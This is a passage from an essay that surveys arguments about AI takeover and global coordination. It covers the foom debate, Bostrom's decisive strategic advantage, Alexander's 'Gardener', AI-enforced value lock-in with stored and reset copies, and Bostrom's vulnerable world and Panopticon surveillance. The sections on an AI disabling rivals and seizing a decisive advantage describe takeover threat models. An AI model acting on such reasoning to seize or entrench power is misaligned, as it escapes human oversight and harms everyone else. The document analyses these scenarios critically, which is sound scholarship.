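
The Baruch Plan had failed partly because no state was strong enough to impose it. A superintelligent AI might be strong enough, and in late 2008 Hanson argued about this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wanted to build a "Friendly" superintelligence. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI that repeatedly uses its new abilities to improve itself further, becoming vastly more capable in a short time.

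Hanson began with the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team was showing the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If any small group could get far ahead by using its tools to improve its tools, this one should have. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

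Yudkowsky thought the better comparison was with the human brain. Evolution had put it together haphazardly, and its cells run less than a millionth as fast as transistors, yet it let one species take over the planet. An AI that could redesign its own thinking would have plenty of faults to correct. Hanson agreed that the faults existed but didn't see how that made them easy to fix. He wrote that he could tell a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

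They also disagreed about how large and fast the jump would be. Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI could go from unimportant to stronger than the rest of the world in about a week. He guessed that this would take sixty doublings of its capability, or one every 2.8 hours, which is far faster than any growth economists have seen. Yudkowsky answered that years of slower progress might come first, and that his argument would survive even if the jump took two years. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that past projects had kept secrets for two years.

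Yudkowsky described three possible situations:

- Progress is smooth enough that nobody gets far ahead, even if developers keep their work to themselves.
- Progress is steeper. One developer will pull away if they all keep secrets, but not if they share.
- Progress has cliffs in it. Even among developers who share everything up to a certain day, one may make the next discovery and be able to take over the world.

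He thought AI belonged in the last group. Hanson worried that talk of cliffs could itself create a war. If several groups believe the winner will take everything, they will refuse to share or trade, and each will treat the others' secrecy as proof that it was right. He said that a project announcing its plan for an AI to take over the world sounded like a declaration of war on everyone else.

Yudkowsky objected that he intended his design to work out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection and act on that, not to impose the programmers' own values. Hanson thought many people would still see it as someone else's idea of what was good for them. Under this design, a few engineers would make the contract on people's behalf, although Hobbes had assumed that people would make it themselves.

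More fundamentally, they feared different futures. Yudkowsky found a world without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". He thought its inhabitants would waste much of what they had on defence and on racing each other to the stars, and nobody could stop a sadist with a powerful enough computer from torturing simulated people in private. If no AI could take over quickly, he hoped that uploads would set up a common system under majority control. Hanson did not rule out a good singleton, but he was wary of the fighting it might take to create one. In a live debate in 2011, he said there was some chance Yudkowsky was right and that somebody should work on the possibility.

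So far, competition between AI companies has looked more like what Hanson described, with several large rivals close enough to overtake one another. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky was talking about what would happen after one system could do most of the work of improving itself.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom tried to estimate how large a lead a project would need to become the single dominant power. He looked at six technologies that the great powers had raced to develop, including the atomic bomb, satellites and intercontinental missiles. In each race, the runner-up was between one month and five years behind. If the step from human-level AI to superintelligence took days or weeks, the leader would usually finish before anyone else had started. If it took decades, there would probably be several superintelligences of similar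 strength.

Between those extremes, a modest lead could still be decisive. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to go from human-level AI to what he called the crossover, the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than all the people working on it. It then takes three more months to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches superintelligence in month 12, but its rival doesn't reach the crossover until month 15. The leader therefore has three months to disable the rival and form a singleton. Bostrom compared the projects to two cyclists on a hill, whose gap widens when the first passes the top and starts down the other side.

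Bostrom's simplest growth model shows how much the leading project's advantage over a rival could grow. In that model a system's capability doubles every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 18 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable as it was then. Bostrom does not apply the model to a second project, but it implies that a rival on the same curve, six months behind, has 79 per cent of the leader's capability when the leader reaches the crossover. When the leader reaches a thousand times the crossover level, the rival is at less than four times that level, so the leader is about 260 times as capable as the rival.

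The model assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader and that each improvement makes the next one easier. Bostrom offered it as an illustration, and other assumptions give a much smaller gap.

In a discussion of the book on Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, Christiano agreed that very fast progress could give one project a decisive advantage, particularly if it surprised most of the world. Otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He thought AI looked better suited to producing things than to fighting, which needs large investments in people and equipment. He therefore thought a state would be more likely to seize a dangerously rich company's assets than to be conquered by the company.

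Another reader, Joshua Fox, cited Cortés and Pizarro, who overthrew two empires with a few hundred men each. Others objected that European diseases had killed huge numbers and that many local people had fought on the Spanish side. Daniel Kokotajlo later answered that an AI could also find local allies. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that one project might win even without a sudden jump in progress. The Industrial Revolution is a difficult case for this view because, as Kokotajlo acknowledges, it concentrated power in a few nations, but there were always several of them, and they kept each other in check.

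### Alexander's Gardener

Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*, also from 2014, drew heavily on Bostrom and Hanson. Alexander asked why competition had not already destroyed everything people care about, and gave four reasons. The world has spare resources, so people can get by while wasting some. Human bodies have limits, so a slave owner who never lets his slaves sleep gets less work out of them. Companies and politicians have to please customers and voters. And people can agree on rules and enforce them.

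He expected technology to weaken most of these. Beings that could copy themselves would use up the spare resources, and machines need no sleep. A company that needs no human workers has less reason to treat people well. New technology might help people coordinate, but not against a superintelligence stronger than all of them together.

He also considered whether one well-run society could isolate itself from the competition. It might ban dangerous research and make its economy serve its people, but its neighbours would not do the same. Eventually it would have to join the competition, spend more and more on its defences, or lose. The taxing power in the example above is in the same position.

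Alexander concluded that the only way to end the competition was "to install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". If an AI could improve itself as quickly as Bostrom thought possible, the first one might be able to suppress every competitor permanently. Alexander thought an AI with the wrong values would destroy everything, and that several AIs at once would compete as ruthlessly as the rats in his example. He therefore argued that people should try to ensure that a single AI wins and that it shares human values.

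The philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticised this choice in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Earlier in *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander had written that people with no central authority are stuck in every trap, but that an authority able to coordinate everything may turn out to be Stalin. Carlsmith observed that by the end of the essay Alexander was willing to "risk Stalin, at least substantially".

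Carlsmith was also uneasy about how closely the remedy resembles the danger. People fear an AI that wants to take control of everything and use it for its own purposes. The Gardener would do the same, and is supposed to differ only in having good purposes. People have learned from experience to distrust anyone who seeks that much power, even those who mean well, and have developed rights, tolerance and checks on government in response. Carlsmith thought these lessons were easy to forget when the world is reduced to agents with goals competing for power, because then all that seems to matter is whether the winner's goals are good.

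He still accepted some control. He thinks governments should stop people from making biological weapons in their basements, and that they should follow the same reasoning for AI if it applies. He objected partly because Alexander had left important factual questions open. Nobody knows how much of a handicap good values are, or how well beings more intelligent than humans would coordinate without a master. Yudkowsky generally expects sufficiently rational agents to avoid such traps.

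### How intense the competition would be

Bostrom's conclusion depends on enjoyable lives being a competitive disadvantage, and *The Future of Human Evolution* discusses reasons they might not be. Mental modules might have to fit together so closely that a bundle about the size of a human mind works best. The need to display good qualities might also preserve some of what people enjoy. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy because a sick one could not maintain it, and humour and music may persuade others in a similar way.

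He did not find this very reassuring. Uploads would have no need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect a mind and certify its abilities using fewer resources than it would take to demonstrate them through song. Some displays also have no value in themselves, such as the ceremonies of the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

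Even if providing good lives is a handicap, it may be a small one. In another example with invented figures, two groups of colonists leave the same place for stars 10 light years apart, travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, so each trip takes 100 years. At each star, their resources double every year until they launch. One group puts everything into its ships. The other uses 1 per cent of its resources for good lives and waits until it has enough for the same launch, which takes about five extra days. After 10,000 trips and more than a million years, the second group has crossed a distance about as wide as our galaxy and is roughly 145 years behind. If it had used half of its resources for good lives, it would have waited an extra year at each star and would be 10,000 years behind.

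Even five days matters eventually in Hanson's model, because he gives the fastest colonists as long as they need to pull ahead. Across one galaxy, though, they would gain barely a star and a half on colonists who spent the 1 per cent. A different method of travel could weaken the competition further. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make many short trips, so selection acts over many generations. Colonists who can cross very long distances in a few trips would go through far fewer generations and may behave differently.

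The example favors the hobbyists because they lose time only while their resources are doubling every year. In the earlier table, a difference of one percentage point left the taxing power with almost nothing. How badly good lives fare therefore depends on whether they slow growth constantly or only delay it occasionally. Nobody yet knows which is more realistic.

### Holding together across space

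A singleton on Earth could not easily control its own colonies. A colony 1,000 light years away would wait at least 2,000 years for an answer to a question. Hanson discussed the problem in a March 1998 email, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*. He wrote that if a group exceeded the permitted speed, the resources needed to catch it would grow roughly exponentially with the length of its lead. The computer scientist Wei Dai suggested that other colonists nearby would have to police such groups.

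Bostrom proposed giving every colony, from the start, a basic desire to follow the singleton's laws. One of those laws would require the colony to give the same desire to any colony it founded. As technology improved, the checks would get stricter, so the probability of defection would approach zero. The singleton could also wait until it had this technology before letting anyone leave.

To stay safe indefinitely, the singleton must reduce each new colony's chance of defecting faster than the number of new colonies grows. It is not quite enough for that chance to approach zero. Suppose the first generation has 100 new colonies, each with a one in 1,000 chance of defecting. If better checks halve that chance every generation while the number of new colonies doubles, the two effects cancel out, and the singleton can expect an average of one defection every ten generations.

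A single defection at the edge of settled space could restart the race that the singleton was meant to prevent, because the rebels could expand to empty stars. It might not matter much if loyal colonies surrounded the rebels and could contain them. Even if every colony obeyed, the singleton's own aims might change over that much time.

### When civilizations meet

Bostrom's definition allows more than one singleton in the universe if they are too far apart to affect each other. In *What is a Singleton?* he notes that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach. It would be a local power, with the same reason to fear a faster-growing neighbour.

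So even a singleton that had ended all competition at home might feel it had to keep competing. If it expected to meet another civilization one day, it would want plenty of territory and weapons by then, and it might spend less on good lives long before the meeting. Bostrom had warned that rival powers on Earth could do the same out of fear of each other. The example of the colonists above suggests that the sacrifice could be small, since a civilization that spends 1 per cent on good lives expands almost as fast as one that spends nothing on them. Two singletons might also reach an agreement when they met, but they would have no higher authority to enforce it. Hobbes described kings as being in the same position.

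## Whether a coordinator's rule would decay or become permanent, since 2008

The governments that controlled their subjects' lives most completely have mostly been short-lived. Hitler promised a thousand-year Reich, but military defeat ended it after about twelve years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began moving the country towards a market economy.

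In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) asked whether totalitarian regimes fail because of something in their nature or whether the world has been lucky. If they always fail within a lifetime or so, a tyrannical world government would be a terrible but temporary disaster. If the world has been lucky, a future regime might learn from earlier ones and last.

Hitler's defeat is weak evidence either way, since his regime might have lasted much longer if it had won the war. The Soviet and Chinese regimes softened after a change of leader, and Caplan thought succession was the weak point. *What the Future Holds*, his blog post of extracts from his chapter, describes what he called the totalitarian dilemma. A regime lasts only if its next leaders still believe in it. But while freer countries exist, it has to expose those future leaders to outside influences or fall dangerously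 behind, and what they see may destroy their belief. One family has ruled North Korea for three generations by cutting the population off from the outside world, and the country is now far poorer than South Korea.

A world government would not face this dilemma, because there would be no foreign countries to admire or fall behind. Caplan concluded that the main political danger was movement towards world government, and the main technological danger was anything that helped rulers solve the problem of succession.

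He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He admitted that this involved a lot of guesswork, and said he had never lost sleep over it. But he warned people who want the world to unite against other threats, such as global warming or asteroids, that unification might be more dangerous than the threat.

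### Rulers who do not die and subjects who do not rebel

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* takes up Caplan's argument and says that surveillance, the engineering of people's behaviour and longer lives for leaders could remove the old causes of collapse. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, thinks AI could bring several of these developments within years or decades.

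MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had been able to upload his mind, or to train an AI that closely imitated him. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted forever if no outsider interfered. But that assumes the copies would trust one another. Stalin had many of his colleagues shot, and a copy that shared his suspicions might well suspect the other copies. A ruler who wants to stay in power forever may do better with deputies more obedient than himself.

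MacAskill expects most of the beings that people create in future to be AIs, whose preferences their makers can choose. He thinks people may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator's subjects might then support him sincerely, and if he could be certain that they would never rebel, he would have no reason to spy on them.

In *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, an online discussion, one participant doubted that anyone could control human nature for more than a hundred generations. Children inherit a random mixture of their parents' genes, people choose partners a planner would not have chosen, and the effects of careful breeding usually disappear within a few generations. Another participant replied that a world government might use advanced genetic engineering to make people docile. The objection is even weaker for a population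 of digital minds, because files can be copied without this random mixing.

Some people might make their own beliefs permanent without a dictator's orders. MacAskill gives the examples of a religious zealot who makes himself incapable of doubting his faith and a political extremist who proves his loyalty by making it irreversible. Ordinary people might do something similar under social pressure, such as making themselves permanently horrified by views their community finds offensive. This would matter most if the same people held power for a very long time.

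New technology has often brought down old regimes, but that could stop. MacAskill argues that people may eventually have made nearly all the important inventions. Rulers would then face few surprises, and superintelligent advisers would help them avoid mistakes and prepare for floods and epidemics.

A permanent order might not need a central coordinator. If defending a star system is much easier than conquering one, whoever settles a system first could keep it indefinitely. The initial division of space might then last as long as civilization does, whether settlers got their stars by arriving first, by winning an auction or under some carefully designed scheme.

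### How an AI could hold a set of values fixed

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, and that this was one reason to think the present century might be the most important in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he conceded that his treatment was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman worked out the argument at length in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can.

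Following their argument, MacAskill supposes that one power already dominates the world and wants its constitution to last for ever. It could proceed like this:

1. It trains an AI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It lets the AI run the country, or builds robot soldiers and police that obey the constitution and consult the AI when the meaning is unclear. They also stop anyone from building soldiers or police with other loyalties.
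3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It lets its working AIs learn, which may gradually change their goals. From time to time it therefore reloads the original AI to check them, and resets any that have drifted.

MacAskill compares the checking to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court. Two countries could use the same method to make a treaty permanent if each could verify what the other's military and police AIs were built to do. They would need to understand the inside of an AI much better than anyone does now.

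Several copies can protect the constitution from gradual damage as well as from destruction. Suppose there are five, and each has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in any year. Once a year the system compares them, accepts the version that most of them share, and repairs the others. It loses the constitution only if three or more copies fail in the same year. If they fail independently, the chance of that is

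10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways in which exactly three and exactly four of the copies can fail.

That is still too high for a million years, during which the system would have about ten such failures on average. But small changes greatly reduce the risk. With nine copies, the yearly chance of losing the majority is about one in 80 million, and the chance of it happening at any time in a million years is about 1 per cent. Keeping five copies but comparing them every month would reduce the million-year risk to about 7 per cent.

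The weak point is the assumption that the copies fail independently. Suppose there is also a one in 1,000 chance each year that something corrupts all of them together, such as a fault in software they share or an attacker who has found a way into every site. The total risk is then a hundred times higher than before, and no number of extra copies will bring it below one in 1,000. Running the copies on different software might help. But if the designers made a mistake when they first trained the AI, every copy contains it, so comparing the copies won't reveal the mistake and each reset will restore it.

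Keeping the file intact would also be much easier than controlling how an AI applies it. If a constitution gives rights to every "person", an AI will eventually have to decide whether that includes uploads, or minds that nobody has yet imagined. An original AI taken out of storage after a thousand years won't understand the cases it has to judge. If it studies the new world enough to understand them, its views may change, as those of the working AIs did.

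Keeping an AI's goals fixed while it learns would be easier if they were stored in a separate file that learning never changed. In today's systems, training alters connections that hold both knowledge and goals. A regime determined to prevent its AI's goals from drifting could forbid any reasoning that might change them, and Finnveden and colleagues mention stopping progress in philosophy as an extreme version. But it is hard to see how a government could do that and still allow technology to advance, because people often have to settle philosophical questions before they can use a new technology safely.

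### Whether large organisations rot

Hanson was one of the critics of Karnofsky's account of lock-in. In *Will World Government Rot?* he points out that many complicated systems decay even when nobody attacks them. For example, programmers keep adding features to a large piece of software and adapting it to new machines, until parts that used to be separate depend on one another. Each further change then takes more work, so they make fewer. They can tidy up the code for a while, but they nearly always end up replacing it with new code.

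Laws become tangled in a similar way. The Roman emperor Justinian had his lawyers simplify Roman law, and Napoleon later adapted the result and spread it across Europe. Old companies grow more slowly than young ones, and industries with only a few firms produce fewer innovations. Empires rise and fall. Life on Earth has kept spreading and diversifying, even though individual organisms age and die.

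Hanson isn't sure which of these a world government would resemble. He asks whether very simple rules and largely independent parts might slow the decay. He also worries about a less formal kind of coordination, in which officials and experts in different countries increasingly belong to one community and governments have become reluctant to depart from its consensus on matters such as medicine, finance and nuclear power.

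The comparisons are loose, and several depend on competition. Programmers can replace an old program because they are outside it and can write another, and customers can leave a slow old company for a new one. A world government could become just as rigid, but nobody would be outside it to build a replacement. Hanson notes that old companies grow more slowly than young ones but are no more likely to die. So a world government might decay and still survive, leaving its subjects with a bad coordinator for a very long time.

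In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of ageing in historical states, using methods that medical researchers apply to deaths and engineers apply to breakdowns. According to the website Resilience, they compiled a list of 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and got similar results from Seshat, an existing database with 291 entries. CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, describes a strict version of their own list that counts a state as having ended once it has lost its independence for more than 25 years.

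A state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its foundation and then levelled off, so a few states lasted for thousands of years. A person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles about every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. Scheffer and colleagues suggest that environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few at everyone else's expense may weaken states over time. The archaeologist Tim Kohler, one of the team, thinks a drought or other disaster is often only the trigger, and that its effect depends on how well the society was already working.

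This gives Hanson some support, but the evidence is mixed. In an earlier study of 42 empires, Samuel Arbesman found that an empire was as likely to end at the age of 20 as at 200. The levelling off is also hard to interpret, because the weakest states disappear first. If half of a group of states had a 50 per cent chance of falling in any century and the other half had a 5 per cent chance, the average risk among those still standing would drop from 27.5 per cent in the first century to about 8 per cent in the fifth, even though no state had become stronger. The surviving states in the real data may therefore have become more likely to fall as they aged, while the average risk stayed level.

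Unlike all these states, a world government would have no neighbours to conquer it. CSER planned to record later which states were conquered and which collapsed or changed in other ways. Until somebody separates these cases, the figures can't show how long a state without enemies would last. None of the 324 states had computers either. Scheffer still thinks the mechanisms matter today. According to the University of Exeter's account of the study, some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do so. A government that had made its constitution unchangeable could not reinvent itself in this way to survive a crisis.

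### How small the risk would have to be

Even a very stable government will probably fall eventually if it runs a small risk in every century. If the risk is *r* per century and never changes, the chance of lasting *n* centuries is

(1 − *r*)^*n*.

| Risk of collapse per century | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
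| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.007% | 99.9% | 99% | 50% |

A government with a 1 per cent risk of falling each century would be far safer than most in history, but its chance of lasting a million years would be less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. To have an even chance, it would have to reduce the risk to about 0.007 per cent per century, or roughly one in 14,000. This risk covers every possible cause, including rebellion, sabotage, a split among its own AIs and a mistake about some new technology.

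Storage would be a small part of the problem. The nine copies in the earlier example would account for less than a fiftieth of the permitted risk, but a shared fault with even a 0.1 per cent chance of ruining the system in each century would exceed the permitted risk many times over.

Lasting a thousand years, the period Caplan had in mind, would be much easier. A government with a 1 per cent risk of falling each century would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long, and even one with a 10 per cent risk would have a better than one in three chance. Hanson's rot might therefore rule out a million-year tyranny but still allow one that lasted thirty or forty generations.

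The table also holds the risk constant, whereas rulers would try to reduce it. MacAskill describes a government secure for only ten years that uses them to make itself secure for the next twenty, then uses the twenty to prepare for the next forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If this strategy works, the decisive moment could come long before anyone has the technology for permanent rule.

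A government's chance of lasting depends on whether each new period is safer than the last. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of falling in its first ten years, 5 per cent in the next twenty and 2.5 per cent in the forty after that, with the risk continuing to halve as the periods double. Its chance of never falling is then about 81 per cent. If the risk stays at 10 per cent in every period, the government is certain to fall eventually, but because the periods keep getting longer, it still has about a 17 per cent chance of lasting a million years. If the government decays and the risk rises from one period to the next, it is much less likely to last.

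MacAskill thinks rulers will have strong reasons to start entrenching their rule. During very rapid technological change, they will want protection against new weapons and ideologies, and some of the same measures will also protect them from their opponents. Rulers who expect to live indefinitely will have more to gain from staying in office. He acknowledges that nothing so far has escaped change for long, but he compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. The comparison shows that unpredictable change can end, but it is not evidence that history works that way.

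He estimates that uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be, measured as expected variance, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of that fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from people.

### Well-meant rules and mistaken values

A permanent coordinator could do harm even if its founders were decent people with good intentions, because they could be wrong about what is good and nobody could later correct the mistake. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares the search for a nearly ideal future to an expedition looking for an island, which the crew will probably find if it is large and close, or if they navigate well. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the island is small. If a very good future depended on getting ten separate moral questions right, and people had an 80 per cent chance with each, they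 would get all ten right only about 11 per cent of the time.

The US Constitution is a good test of the idea of asking the founders' ghosts. MacAskill cites it as an example of lasting values, and says the founders' liberal principles might shape the very distant future if the United States gets superintelligence first and builds those principles into its institutions. But the Constitution of 1787 also protected slavery, which Americans abolished by amendment in 1865, after a civil war. An AI that faithfully enforced the original meaning and blocked any change to it would have prevented that amendment, and many of the founders would have thought it was working as intended.

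People today cannot be sure that their own morals contain nothing as bad. MacAskill cites the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science usually advances when older scientists die and a new generation with better views replaces them. If moral progress works similarly, a society that designs its children or its AIs to share its present values could accidentally stop that progress. A dictator who lives forever would be in a worse position, because he would never have to listen to anyone who disagrees with him.

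MacAskill points out that refusing to make anything permanent can look reckless too, since a society that leaves everything open might fall a century later to fascists with no scruples about making their own rule permanent. A society might instead entrench a way of revising its rules and leave most of the rules open. That would protect the next generation's ability to correct mistakes, as long as the method of revision was sound. Deciding every change by popular vote, for example, would do nothing for beings who had no vote, and requiring unanimity might prevent any change.

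Hanson invented futarchy, a system in which people vote on measurable goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. He once hoped that a world government using futarchy to pursue a long-term goal, such as settling the stars, might save civilization from collapse. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he admits that he had overlooked the most worrying case, a "competent mal-valued world government", which would pursue bad goals effectively. Earlier forms of government didn't seem capable of running the whole world for long, so their bad goals could do only limited harm.

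His example is a government whose goal is to preserve itself for as long as possible while keeping its residents happy. It might be very good at preventing rivals, yet let its culture drift until the population dwindled comfortably towards extinction. Its citizens would have little to complain about, so they might never vote for a different goal.

In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson argues that the weakness of past governments may have been useful. Because they ran things badly, they left much of life to competition, which weeded out customs that didn't work. Better government would make places with good goals do much better and those with bad goals decline faster. He expects the successful places to win out in the long run, though the transition could be painful. That could happen only if there were still several places with different governments, and a single world government would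 leave just one.

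## How much surveillance and force the coordinator would need, since 2018

Caplan had warned that uniting the world against a danger might be worse than the danger itself. Whether he was right depends partly on how dangerous future inventions will be and how much control it would take to prevent their misuse. Bostrom addressed both questions in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks luck, more than care, explains why nobody has drawn one.

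Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop their research without telling them why, and they would have found the secret anyway. No government could have collected all the glass and batteries. Eventually somebody would have blown up a city, and others would have done the same.

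According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes that nearly everybody condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially when their security is at stake.
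- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event that kills at least 15 per cent of the world's people or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than 7.5 per cent of humanity. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

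### Four kinds of danger

Bostrom calls the glass-and-battery case "easy nukes". It is dangerous because so many people could do it. Even if almost nobody wants to destroy a city, a few people in a very large population will. A weapon that is harder to make can pose the same kind of threat if it does more damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small atomic bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a germ that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

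In the "safe first strike" scenario, the danger comes from states with ordinary motives. During the Cold War, each superpower had missile submarines that were expected to survive a surprise attack, so attacking first would still have meant retaliation. Bostrom imagines that a technology makes submarines easy to track and that missile launches are hard to detect. Each government would then have reason to attack first, even if both preferred peace.

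Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario is a planet-wide version of Hardin's pasture. In it, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it really is. Nobody does much harm alone, but ordinary driving, farming and manufacturing together warm the world by 15 or 20 degrees.

The last danger is an accident. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment starts a reaction that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 6 megatons of TNT. It released 15 because one form of lithium, which they had assumed would not contribute, added to the explosion.

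Competition can also cause accidents. If the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that their first bomb would set fire to the atmosphere, they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get a bomb first. Bostrom sees the same problem in a race to build superintelligence.

| Danger | Who would cause it | Powers that could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes (Type-1) | A few people with extreme motives | Preventive policing in every state, and global governance if some states refuse |
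| Safe first strike (Type-2a) | Powerful states | Global governance |
| Worse global warming (Type-2b) | Very many people, each doing a little harm | Ordinary regulation, and global governance to make every state take part |
| Surprising strangelets (Type-0) | Researchers who believe they are being careful | Better assessment of risks, if it leads people to stop |

A coordinator's power to punish would do little to prevent a physics experiment from accidentally creating dangerous strangelets, because even a perfectly united world would approve the experiment if everyone believed it was safe.

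### Slowing technology or changing people

The four responses Bostrom considers are restricting technology, changing what people want, policing individuals far more effectively, and creating a global authority that can bind states.

He rejects a general halt to technology, which he thinks would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing the most dangerous research and speeding up protective research, so that defences arrive first. For example, he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for making bombs easier to build. This gains time, but it doesn't solve the problem if a weapon has no good defence.

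Changing motives would help most where only a few governments matter. A safe first strike would be much less frightening if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing motives would help much less against easy nukes. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization would lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would need. If the number needed could be anywhere from one to ten thousand, with each factor of ten equally likely, halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only when the number needed falls between the new total and the old one. Halving covers about 0.3 of a factor of ten, and the whole range covers four, so the chance of that is about 7.5 per cent.

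### Stopping people whom no penalty deters

The fine on Ostrom's herders works because each herder weighs it against his profits. Someone who wants to kill millions and doesn't mind dying makes no such comparison, so even guaranteed punishment would not deter him. The police have to catch nearly every such person before he acts.

An example with invented figures, which are not Bostrom's, shows how demanding this is. Suppose a million people are able to cause a catastrophe, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any given year. The world can then expect one attempt a year. If the police stop 99 per cent of attempts, each person has a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million of succeeding, and the chance of a century without a success is

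(1 − 1/100,000,000)^100,000,000 ≈ 37%.

The result depends at least as much on how many people have the ability as on how good the police are.

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Chance of a safe century, no attempts stopped | 99% stopped | 99.99% stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| 1 million | practically zero | 37% | 99% |
| 8 billion | practically zero | practically zero | practically zero |

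Limiting the ability to a thousand people, with no policing, is safer than letting a million have it and stopping 99 per cent of their attempts. That favours some of the narrower measures Bostrom suggests, such as background checks in certain laboratories, or having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that customers don't need their own machines. These measures work only while the weapon requires rare skills or equipment. Once anyone can make it at home, the bottom row of the table applies.

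If there is one real attempt per million people each year, and the police wrongly accuse one innocent person in 10,000, they accuse a hundred innocent people for every real attempt. By Ostrom's test, which compares the chances of punishing the guilty and the innocent, these police would be an almost perfect authority. Bostrom expects that the public would probably accept jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter after losing a few major cities.

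### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what very intensive policing might look like, Bostrom describes a system named after the Panopticon, a prison designed so that a guard could watch any inmate. It works like this:

1. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. They may take it off only in places that have enough sensors of their own.
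2. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to computers, where AI classifies what the wearer is doing, including hand movements and nearby objects.
3. If something looks suspicious, the recording goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches it.
4. The officer can ask the wearer to explain or to show a better view, and can send a drone, an inspector or armed police.

Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide names and faces until investigators need them. Other people and AI systems watch the officers. The names seem more satirical than promotional.

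Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could monitor everyone in the world for less than 1 per cent of world output. He thinks it might save money overall by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. For today's population of a little over 8 billion, it would cost roughly $1.15 trillion a year, about two-fifths of SIPRI's estimate of world military spending in 2025.

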